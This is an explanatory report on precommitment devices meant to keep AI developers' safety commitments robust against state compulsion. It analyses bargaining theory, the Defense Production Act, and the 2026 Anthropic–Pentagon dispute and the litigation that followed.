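# Precommitment devices meant to keep AI safety commitments robust to state compulsion

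## What a precommitment device does and how to test one

AI developers have promised to withhold, restrict or safeguard models that pass certain levels of danger. A government that wants such a model anyway can order the company to break its promise or punish the company for keeping it. A precommitment device is an arrangement that a developer makes in advance so that the promise will be hard or impossible to abandon later. Proposals include contract terms that limit what a military customer may do, technical limits inside the product, regular public statements that no secret demand has arrived, promises to disclose government orders, independent trustees, operations in several countries, and safety rules that legislators write into law.

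Economists developed the idea of precommitment for wage talks, house sales and central banks, and technology companies later tried several of the devices in disputes with police and intelligence agencies over customer data. It became a practical matter for AI in 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, fell out with the US government over military use of its products. State compulsion is a government's use of a legal order or a threat of punishment to make a developer act against its own policy. An override occurs when the government gets what the developer's commitment would have withheld. The main question about any device is whether it could stop a determined government or would only make an override slower, more visible or more burdensome.

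### Conditional safety commitments

Most of the promises at stake are conditional safety commitments, in which a developer promises that if a model reaches a stated level of danger, stated safeguards or limits will apply. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, that a developer whose model has capability X must delay release or further development until mitigations Y are in place. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published such frameworks. OpenAI's barred the company from releasing a model that still rated "high" for danger after safeguards, and from continuing to develop one that still rated "critical". In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework during 2025, and note that most risk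 management of this kind remains voluntary.

One of the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, covers, for example, models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For models at that level, Anthropic commits to maintaining ASL-3 protections (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a label modelled on laboratory biosafety levels). These include classifiers, which are separate programs that scan what users ask and what the model answers and block dangerous exchanges. They also include testing by people who try to break the safeguards, and security controls against theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model and,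 as Karnofsky points out, may also be able to undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

Suppose a defence agency asks for that model with the classifiers switched off. The policy does little to prevent this. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a change, and the board can approve it. The board must first consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with some power over the board, but doesn't need the trustees' agreement. The main constraint is that Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. The agency might not need a policy change at all, because the ASL-3 protections already allow exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users.

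Anthropic calls the policy a "living document" and published nine versions of it between September 2023 and July 2026. Many of the changes were small. For example, the May 2025 entry in the online version history (Anthropic, 2026) records an amended footnote that widened the class of treacherous insiders the ASL-3 security standard does not have to stop. The February 2026 rewrite changed much more. Before it, Anthropic had committed to bringing the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Since then, it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures by itself. It argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace.

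Reactions to Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy were divided. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research group, preferred candour about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a matter of trust, since Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, argued for the rewrite and now regards the earlier strategy of specific commitments as a mistake.

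Officials can learn from that rewrite that Anthropic will revise a promise that has become too hard to keep, and a government has many ways to make a promise harder to keep. No government forced the rewrite, so it is not evidence that Anthropic yields to officials. A company that can revise its promises can refuse a government's demand, but it cannot claim to be unable to comply, and that claim is much harder to argue with.

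### The power to bind oneself

The classic account of why inability helps is *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956). Schelling argued that in a negotiation "weakness is often strength", because a party that has given up the freedom to concede leaves the other side to do the conceding. Suppose a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows what it is worth to him, so simply refusing to pay more is not convincing. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

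Schelling attached conditions to precommitment that matter for AI companies. The other side must see and understand the commitment, or the person making it gives up flexibility for nothing. The commitment must also come before the threat, because making oneself unreachable doesn't help if the other side is already bound to carry the threat out. Even a commitment that meets these conditions can be undone. In Schelling's example, a buyer bets a third person that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the third person a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third person collects nothing. On this view, most contractual commitments only change the person with whom one has to negotiate. They help to the extent that the new person is harder to reach or has less reason to give way.

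The essay *Precommitments* starts from the best-known example of precommitment, in which Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He was guarding against his own later wishes, and his crew, with wax in their ears, had no reason to untie him. A developer that fears state compulsion is guarding against an outside party that can force its way in, threaten staff and, given time, change the law. So a device that would hold a company to its commitments despite commercial temptation may do little against a state.

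### Four ways a device can work

Some devices make compliance impossible. Schelling's examples are the time lock on a bank vault and the trucks whose signs announce that the driver does not control the alarm and locks. A robber who reads the sign knows that threatening the driver is useless. An AI developer does something similar if it never trains a dangerous skill into a model, or if it builds a service so that it cannot read its customers' data. The protection lasts only until someone adds what was left out. A developer that holds the weights and employs the engineers can often do this, and a state may order it to try.

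A law can make the demand itself illegal. Schelling observed that when US diplomats negotiate under limits set by Congress, their position holds because their partners can see that Congress will not reconvene in time to change those limits. Congress could still change them eventually. A safety floor, meaning a minimum safeguard that the law requires and that neither a company nor an official may waive alone, would work the same way. It is strong against an official who acts alone, but a government with a legislative majority could remove it after months, perhaps years. An executive that interprets the statute its own way can also get much of what it wants before a court rules.

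Another device is to move the decision to someone else. Schelling imagined an agent with authority to pay $16,000 and a board of directors that cannot meet for months. The equivalents for an AI company are a trustee body (a group with no financial stake that holds some power over the board or over safety decisions) or a subsidiary under another country's law. This has the same weakness as the house buyer's bet, because the state can press whoever now holds the decision. In a footnote, Schelling suggested using a third party whose whole business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. A trustee would need that kind of reputation and would also need to be out of reach of the state's penalties.

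The remaining approach leaves the state free to act but makes sure that people see it. Schelling borrowed the journalist Walter Lippmann's image of the plate-glass window in a jeweller's shop, which anyone can break, but not without causing an uproar. Two devices for technology companies follow this logic. A warrant canary is a regular statement that no secret demand has arrived, so its disappearance signals that one has. A disclosure trigger is a promise to tell the public when a stated event occurs. Both need an audience. Schelling foresaw that a party may try to shut out a public that strengthens its opponent, as a gag order does by legally banning the disclosure of a demand.

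### When an override pays

A model of central bank independence is relevant to how much these devices can achieve against a state. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann first published it in 1992 and summarises it in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003). A government appoints a central banker who cares more about low inflation than it does, but it can still dismiss or overrule him, though doing so would damage it politically. In ordinary times the banker follows his own judgement. Under extreme pressure he gives the government what it wants, up to the point where being overruled would be no worse for him. The government never has to overrule him, but the bank still gives in, "not all the time, and not all the way, but some".

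The same reasoning applies to a developer that has promised to withhold something from the state. Let V be the value to the state of getting it. If the state took it over the developer's objection, it would face delay and litigation and lose cooperation and public support. Let K be the total burden of these on the state. The state overrides the objection when V is greater than K. Let P be the penalty the state can impose for refusing, and let C be what the commitment is worth to the developer. The developer gives in when P is greater than C.

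Suppose the state's demands are spread evenly in value from 0 to 100. With K at 10, the state drops every demand worth less than 10, which is 10% of them. A stronger device that raises K to 30 stops 30% of demands, but only the least valuable ones. Those demands are worth 15 on average, compared with 50 for all demands, so stopping them denies the state only 9% of the total value it sought (0.3 × 15 / 50). With K at 10, the share is 1%.

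A demand is determined if its value exceeds any override cost the device can impose, so for this device every demand above 30 is determined. The even spread keeps the arithmetic simple. Nobody has measured V or K for an advanced AI model, and real demands probably cluster, with many routine requests near the bottom and a few wartime ones near the top. A modest K would then stop more than 30% of demands but would still do little to stop the wartime ones.

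Above the threshold, K can still protect part of a commitment if the state's demand can be divided. Suppose V is 80 and K is 30. An override would leave the state 50 ahead, so it should accept any offer worth at least 50, and a developer that sees this can concede that much and keep the rest. Lohmann's banker behaves this way. Real cases are therefore hard to interpret, because a record without overrides may mean that the device worked or that the developer kept giving way before an override happened. Some demands can't be divided, such as a demand for the model's weights, because a state with a copy can run and alter the model as it likes.

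The state can also get the model by threatening the developer. Let K be 80 and V be 50, so that taking the model by force is not worthwhile. If the commitment is worth 40 to the developer (C = 40) and the state can credibly threaten losses of 60, the developer hands the model over. The state loses almost nothing, because it does not have to carry out a threat that succeeds. Raising K does not prevent this. A developer can prevent it by staking so much reputation on the promise that C exceeds any likely penalty, by giving the decision to people whom the penalty does not hurt, or by making compliance impossible, so that punishment gains the state nothing. In the last case, officials must also believe that compliance is impossible, because if they suspect a bluff they may punish the company anyway.

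K also varies. For Lohmann, the political penalty for breaking an institution depends on who is watching. Voters can throw a government out, but they follow only simple events such as the dismissal of a central banker. Specialists can follow the details, but they have much less power to punish, and they forgive departures that they think circumstances justify. Only specialists would notice an order to loosen a classifier, and in a war many of them might excuse it. If so, K tends to be lowest when V is highest, which weakens any device that relies on public reaction.

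Lohmann's best example of a well-defended institution is the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The central government tried to restructure the central banking system in the 1950s and again after unification. The regional governments resisted both times to protect their right to appoint most of the bank's council. The central government eventually got what it wanted, or close to it, after delays and political damage. This happened in peacetime, in a mature democracy, to an institution with powerful defenders, and an AI company's safety policy is much less well protected.

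### Release, withholding and the powers behind them

Officials may demand a model that the developer meant to hold back, or order the developer to withdraw one it had judged fit to offer. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had stopped general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace. An agency that wanted those models would be pushing for release. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would let the government block risky training. In that case, a developer would have asked for the compulsion to withhold.

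A device's usefulness depends on the direction of the state's demand. A trustee veto over releases does nothing against an order to withdraw a model. Weights in a second country might let a company keep serving customers despite a ban at home, which is welcome if the ban is foolish but dangerous if it is sound. V measures how much officials want something, which can differ widely from how much good it would do, so there is a case for flexible devices. Lohmann holds that a good institution must be both credible and flexible, since a fixed inflation target is bad policy in a bank run or a war. Similarly, thresholds that a company wrote in 2023 can be wrong by 2026. On that view, K is about right if it stops casual demands but lets grave ones through. Anyone who thinks that some models are too dangerous for any government to hold will want a K too high for any official to overcome.

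US officials have several powers to draw on:

- Under the Defense Production Act the president can compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires and can control the distribution of materials and services, although, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes, there is dispute over how far the government could use it to control AI development.
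- Export controls let the Commerce Department forbid a company to offer a technology to foreigners without a licence.
- As a customer, the Pentagon can cancel contracts or issue a supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars it from certain government work.
- Warrants, court orders and national security letters (demands for records that the FBI issues without a judge) can oblige a company to hand over data or help an investigation, sometimes under a gag order.
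- Congress can pass a new statute.

### Four questions for every case

The cases differ in law, technology and country, but the same four questions apply to each.

1. Can the state still get what it wants? The answer has to include other suppliers. If a rival will provide the same capability without the safeguard, V is small for the developer that refuses, and its promise can survive intact while the danger it was meant to prevent arrives anyway.
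2. At what cost? Delay may last days or years, and officials may also pay in court defeats, in engineers who refuse to help, or in votes. A cost that falls only on the company is a penalty, and it does not deter the state at all.
3. Will the public know? Timing counts here, since news that arrives after the state has its copy of the weights cannot prevent anything, though it may raise the price of the next demand. So does the audience's ability to understand what it has learned.
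4. Who can undo the device? If the company's own board can, the state will press the board. If trustees can, it will press them, and if only a legislature can, the device lasts as long as the votes do. If nobody can, the state must rebuild the missing capability itself or go without.

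## The Defense Production Act as a power to order a model

Of the powers US officials could use against an AI developer's commitments, the Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to a direct order to supply a model. Congress passed it during the Korean War to let the president steer private industry for national defence. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), but it never issued an order, so no court has decided how far the Act applies to AI models. The available guidance is the statute, its regulations, and a few lawyers' interpretations of both.

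### What the Act can compel

The original Act had seven titles. At the first renewal, in 1953, Congress kept Titles I, III and VII and let the rest expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The expired titles included Title II, which gave the government the power to requisition property. Under today's Act, the government can make a company do business with it but no longer has a general power to take the company's property. Title III offers loans, purchase commitments and subsidies to firms that expand supply, without compelling them to do so.

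Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two kinds of power in the central provision of Title I, the part of the Act that allows compulsion. The president can use a priority order to put a government contract ahead of a company's other work. An AI developer under such an order would answer the Pentagon's requests before anyone else's, using the same product every customer gets. Defence agencies routinely place such orders, including for software. The Act also lets the president make a capable company accept and perform a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the president thinks national defence requires.

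Presidents have used the allocation power far less. The government used it to ration aluminium and copper in the Korean War, and two administrations used it to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, Baker (2021) examined how the Act might apply to AI and noted that the government had barely used the allocation power since Korea. Nobody has tested in court whether "conditions" can include the terms on which a company lets people use an AI model.

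Title VII lets the government collect information, and President Biden relied on that power in his 2023 executive order on AI. The order, since rescinded, required leading developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. The National Taxpayers Union, in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, called this an overreach. The order did not require any developer to supply or change a model, but such reports tell officials which unreleased models exist, and officials need to know that before they can demand one. Rozenshtein thinks Biden's order also makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. Biden's order does not determine whether the Act authorizes any particular Title I order.

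### The same model without contractual limits

Rozenshtein considers two demands the Pentagon could make. He treats as likelier a demand for Claude exactly as it is, but without the contract terms that forbid its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The legality of that demand depends on whether Claude without those terms is the same product.

The government would argue that a model supplied under a different contract is still the same product, because its weights and capabilities are the same. It could place a priority order on that basis, or it could use the allocation power, for which the statute's language about conditions is very broad.

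Anthropic would answer that its usage limits are part of the service it sells and that it offers Claude to no one without them, so the Pentagon is ordering a new product. Baker reports that some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe they can force a company to accept contracts for things it does not ordinarily make. He thinks Congress would have had to state such a power clearly and did not.

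The Commerce Department's regulation on priority orders, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13, helps Anthropic somewhat by letting a company reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". A company may also refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and a usage policy that applies to every customer looks like an established term. But the Commerce Department can override both grounds, so the executive branch can remove these defences against its own demand. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Courthouse News, thinks the government might try to overrule a refusal and that litigation would be realistic if neither side backed down.

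Anthropic could also argue from Section 707 of the Act, which forbids companies to impose different terms on priority orders than on comparable orders from other customers. That rule protects the government from worse treatment than others get, which suggests that the Act normally guarantees equal treatment. A developer that applies the same prohibitions to everyone could say that it already complies.

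The argument that a developer sells no version of its model without a given safeguard weakens with every exception the developer makes. Anthropic's policy, for example, allows exemptions from its classifiers for trusted users. If some customers have a version without the safeguard, that version is an existing product, and a priority order for it looks ordinary. A developer that wants to rely on this argument has to refuse that version to everyone, which may mean turning away some legitimate researchers.

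The president may also first have to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs otherwise without seriously disrupting the civilian market, as the Congressional Research Service describes in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That finding would be hard to justify if rival developers were offering similar models without the disputed limits. However, the statute ties this finding to control over a material's general distribution in the civilian market, so officials who want a model for one military customer could argue that they do not need it.

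Bullock, whom Rozenshtein quotes, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favours the government. That seems right for this demand, because the developer would have to change only a contract. Conditional safety commitments that exist only in contract terms are therefore the most exposed to the Act.

### A model retrained without its safeguards

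The government would find it harder to defend a demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and making it would require new engineering work. But the Act's definition of "services" includes development of a critical technology item, so the government could argue that retraining is a development service Anthropic is plainly able to perform.

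The major questions doctrine weighs against this. Under it, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before reading an old or ambiguous statute to give the executive vast power. The Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The doctrine has less force against the Act than against many statutes, because Congress clearly did authorise some compulsion of private companies. Rozenshtein argues that the government's case weakens as its demand moves away from priority access to things the company already makes. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and one judge refused that request. But the FBI relied on a statute that only fills procedural gaps, so the Pentagon would start with a stronger legal basis.

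Anthropic could also argue under the First Amendment that training a model to refuse some requests is an editorial choice, so an order to remove the refusals compels the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, although several justices doubted how far the principle goes. The government would reply that the order concerns what a tool does in a military system, and that nobody takes a targeting program's output for Anthropic's opinion.

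No court has settled which description fits. The claim is much weaker against the demand for different contract terms, because that demand does not require changing the model's behaviour.

The developer also has more time here than in a dispute over terms. Removing a contract clause can take an afternoon, whereas retraining a model requires engineers, computing power and testing, and staff who object can slow it down or resign. A court would have some chance to rule before the new model existed.

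### Classifiers, weights and models held back

Real demands may fall between these two. An order to switch off the classifiers would leave the weights untouched, so the government could present it as a change of settings. The developer's best reply would again be that it doesn't offer anyone the model without classifiers.

An order for a copy of the weights raises a different difficulty, because a developer that sells only access to its models does not supply weights to customers. The title of the Act that once allowed requisition is no longer in force, so the government would have to argue that it was ordering a product or allocating a material. The regulation's exception for items not supplied would remain an obstacle until the Commerce Department set it aside.

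The same regulation has a more specific exception that applies to a model the developer has kept for internal use. A company may reject an order for something it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for it in the previous two years. If it has sold some, it must accept orders up to the quantity or share it sold. The exception therefore happens to favor developers that withhold a model completely over those that release it to a few customers. The Commerce Department can override this exception too.

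Section 104 of the Act bars the government from using Title I to make a private person assist with chemical or biological warfare capabilities unless the president or the president's designee authorises it, and the designee cannot delegate that decision. This narrow safeguard is useful to a developer whose strictest thresholds concern biological weapons because somebody senior must take responsibility, but it does not stop a president who is willing to do so.

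### Penalties, protest and section 707

Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, punishable under the Act by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a leading AI company, but individual executives could go to prison. The government can also ask a court to enforce an order, and anyone who still refuses after the court does so risks contempt.

A company could refuse, wait to be prosecuted and argue that the order was invalid, but few executives would want to test an unsettled statute that way. Rozenshtein, following Bullock, expects that a company would comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. This protects a commitment well only if compliance can be reversed. A company that won could restore its contract terms or turn the classifiers back on, but it could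 not undo what the military had already done with the model, and it could hardly retrieve weights that officials had copied.

Section 707 makes compliance easier still. It protects people from liability for "damages or penalties" for any act or omission that results directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Congress wanted to protect, for example, a factory from lawsuits by customers whose goods arrive late because it put tanks first.

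Section 707's protection from liability makes it harder for a developer to bind itself. A developer could copy the bet made by Schelling's house buyer by promising its customers large damages if it ever removed a safeguard. But if it removed the safeguard because of an order under the Act, section 707 would probably cancel the payment, so the state could undo the commitment without the customers' agreement.

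The protection may also cover compliance with informal government requests. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an aircraft maker had delivered passenger jets late because it put military production first during the Vietnam War, often at the government's informal request. A federal appeals court accepted that the Act could excuse delays caused by informal requests as well as formal orders. A developer that complied with an informal request might try the same defence, although loosening a safeguard is very different from delivering an aircraft late.

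State safety laws present a similar problem. Section 707's reference to "damages or penalties" is not limited to contracts, so it would plausibly cover a fine that a state imposed on a developer for departing from its published safety policy. A valid federal order would in any case prevail over a conflicting state duty. A state could still seek an injunction, since section 707 mentions only damages and penalties, but it would be asking a judge to order what the federal government had forbidden.

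Section 707 leaves some forfeits in place. It protects only what results from the order, so a company that loosened its limits more than the order required would be exposed to liability for the excess. Foreign courts need not honour it. It also does not repay the company's losses, as the Supreme Court held in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), when makers of the herbicide Agent Orange sought reimbursement for their settlement with veterans. Nor can it restore a developer's reputation or stop customers who chose the developer for its limits from leaving.

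### An authority that keeps expiring

Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counted at least 53 renewals since 1950 and one long gap, from October 1990 to August 1991, which Congress later covered retroactively. Another gap opened on 1 October 2025. A law passed that November extended the powers to 30 January 2026, and the annual defence act in December extended them to 30 September 2026.

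The Act's powers are in force in early December 2026 but are due to expire on 11 December. A one-sentence provision in a stopgap spending law, which the president signed on 2 September, moved the expiry to that date (Congressional Record, 2026). As of 30 November, Congress was considering another stopgap, which one senator expected to last until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). That bill would need a separate provision to extend the Act. The Interior Department seems to expect the powers to continue, since it issued new procedures for priority orders in the energy sector just over a week before the expiry date (Headwaters Wire, 2026, *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures*).

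A lapse in the Act's ordering power gives a developer only limited protection. During the 2025 gap, the law firm Haynes Boone explained, agencies could not award new priority-rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. They could arguably still place new orders under rated contracts they had already signed, so a developer with such a contract might remain exposed. Congress could also validate an order retroactively, as it did after 1991, although the Constitution would not let it punish a refusal that was lawful at the time. Sections 707 and 104 never expire, so the liability shield outlasts the power to issue orders.

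The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would extend the expiring powers to 30 September 2031 and narrow Title I. The president could use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill would also limit control over a material's general civilian distribution to one year, with a possible 180-day extension if the president reports to Congress that it is essential (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. In June its supporters offered the same limits as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-August the Senate had no companion bill.

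These limits would add only a small step for a president who wanted to order a model, since presidents declare national emergencies themselves. Neither limit would settle whether the Act can require a company to make a product it does not sell. A sentence from Congress on that question would protect a developer's commitments more than limiting when the Act can be used.

### Leverage without an order

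The government may never need to win any of these arguments. Baker wrote that the "availability of potential authority" is sometimes "sufficient leverage to achieve a result", even if no one invokes the law. Rozenshtein applied this to Hegseth, arguing that he needed only a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour, and suggested that the legal uncertainty might be useful to the Pentagon. Threatening an order without issuing it avoids a court loss that could set a precedent helping every other developer, so officials can use the same uncertainty against the next company.

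Anthropic's case shows that the threat can fail. The company refused, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk, as the law firm Jones Walker recounts. The government had threatened both this designation and use of the Act, though the two were hard to reconcile. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) observed that a proposal to apply the Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, and counted this as evidence against the government's stated reason for punishing the company. The threat therefore somewhat weakened the government's position, but only months later and in a case about something else.

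One refusal is weak evidence of how often such threats work, because successes are harder to see. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by the time Hegseth set his deadline, but outsiders cannot tell how much the Act influenced them. They may simply have wanted the contracts. If officials raise the Act privately and a developer then changes its policy, there is no order to challenge in court, and a promise to publish government orders would not require the company to disclose anything.

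## Contract limits on military use at Anthropic and OpenAI

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February 2026, it was defending two clauses in its usage policy. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic gave these agencies looser terms than the public gets, allowing them to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, run offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. The two clauses barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision.

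The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits on military use for two years. It cleared the company to support top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted this history in its August 2026 ruling and found that the Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

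Only the contract enforced the two limits. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. If an agency had used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic would have found out only if someone told the company.

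### The ultimatum and the ban

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Such a term lets the military use a model for any legal purpose, even one the supplier's own policy prohibits.

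Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, traded draft language from December until early March. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

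At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. Several agencies cut off access that day. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

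On 2 March Michael wrote the memo in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Negotiations continued, and on 4 March he emailed Amodei new contract language and said "we are very close here."

### Two designations and two courts

Congress has given the Pentagon two overlapping powers to exclude a risky supplier, and Hegseth used both against Anthropic. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets him exclude a source from national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, from a 2018 law on supply-chain security, lets the head of an agency bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and subcontracts. Challenges under section 4713 must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March. The suit in San Francisco challenged the section 3252 designation, the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.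 The suit in Washington challenged the section 4713 exclusion.

The two definitions of supply-chain risk have similar wording. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it. Section 4713 refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and its catch-all phrase is "otherwise manipulate".

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin found that the government had not proved this. The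 restrictions drew no complaints for two years, the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement, and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for it.

The government argued that a silent refusal would have worried it just as much. Lin rejected this partly because the government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If that was the real fear, Anthropic would have been penalized even if it had signed the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. A threat gives a company a reason to comply only if complying would avoid the penalty, so a penalty that would have been imposed either way is a poor tool for bargaining with that company.

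Lin held that due process required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to answer before acting. An answer would have been useful because officials misunderstood the product. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude mid-operation, a claim the government later stopped defending. On section 3252, Lin held that Congress was concerned with covert sabotage, which is unlike openly refusing contract terms. Officials also skipped required steps. They gave no account of less intrusive measures they had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating against Anthropic at the time, instead of from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all dealings with the company.

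That ruling does not protect the two limits. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. She ruled against the penalties that went beyond the loss of the Pentagon's business.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion while the case went on. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with the military's AI supply during a conflict. The same judges decided the case 2–1 on 25 September.

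In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a majority that included Judge Neomi Rao, found ample support for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk the statute covers. One reason was that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had sometimes refused government users' requests. The other was a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. The majority accepted that this dispute left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

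The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. Section 4713 normally requires notice before an exclusion, but an agency head can delay it for an urgent national security reason, and the judges thought that prompt notice and a fair hearing afterwards were enough. They concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

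The courts were far apart on the overseas operation. According to the evidence in San Francisco, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude in a conversation with a software vendor. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection. Lin saw no sign of a saboteur in this, but the majority in Washington treated the Pentagon's uncertainty as a risk in itself. The courts differed in a similar way on notice. In its opening brief, Anthropic (2026) said it received the determination on 19 March, 16 days after the date on the document, though a letter announcing the decision had reached it on 4 March.

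The majority's treatment of uncertainty may be the part of the case that matters most to other developers. Any usage limit will produce arguments about borderline cases. If such an argument is itself evidence of supply-chain risk, a developer can be excluded for having a limit and asking questions about it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, makes a related complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), calling the precedent troubling and warning of more uncertainty for contractors.

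### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. At oral argument in May, she had said that she could not see "any evidence of maliciousness" to justify the designation, Law&Crime reported, and had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She had not opposed the government throughout the case, since she joined the April order refusing a stay.

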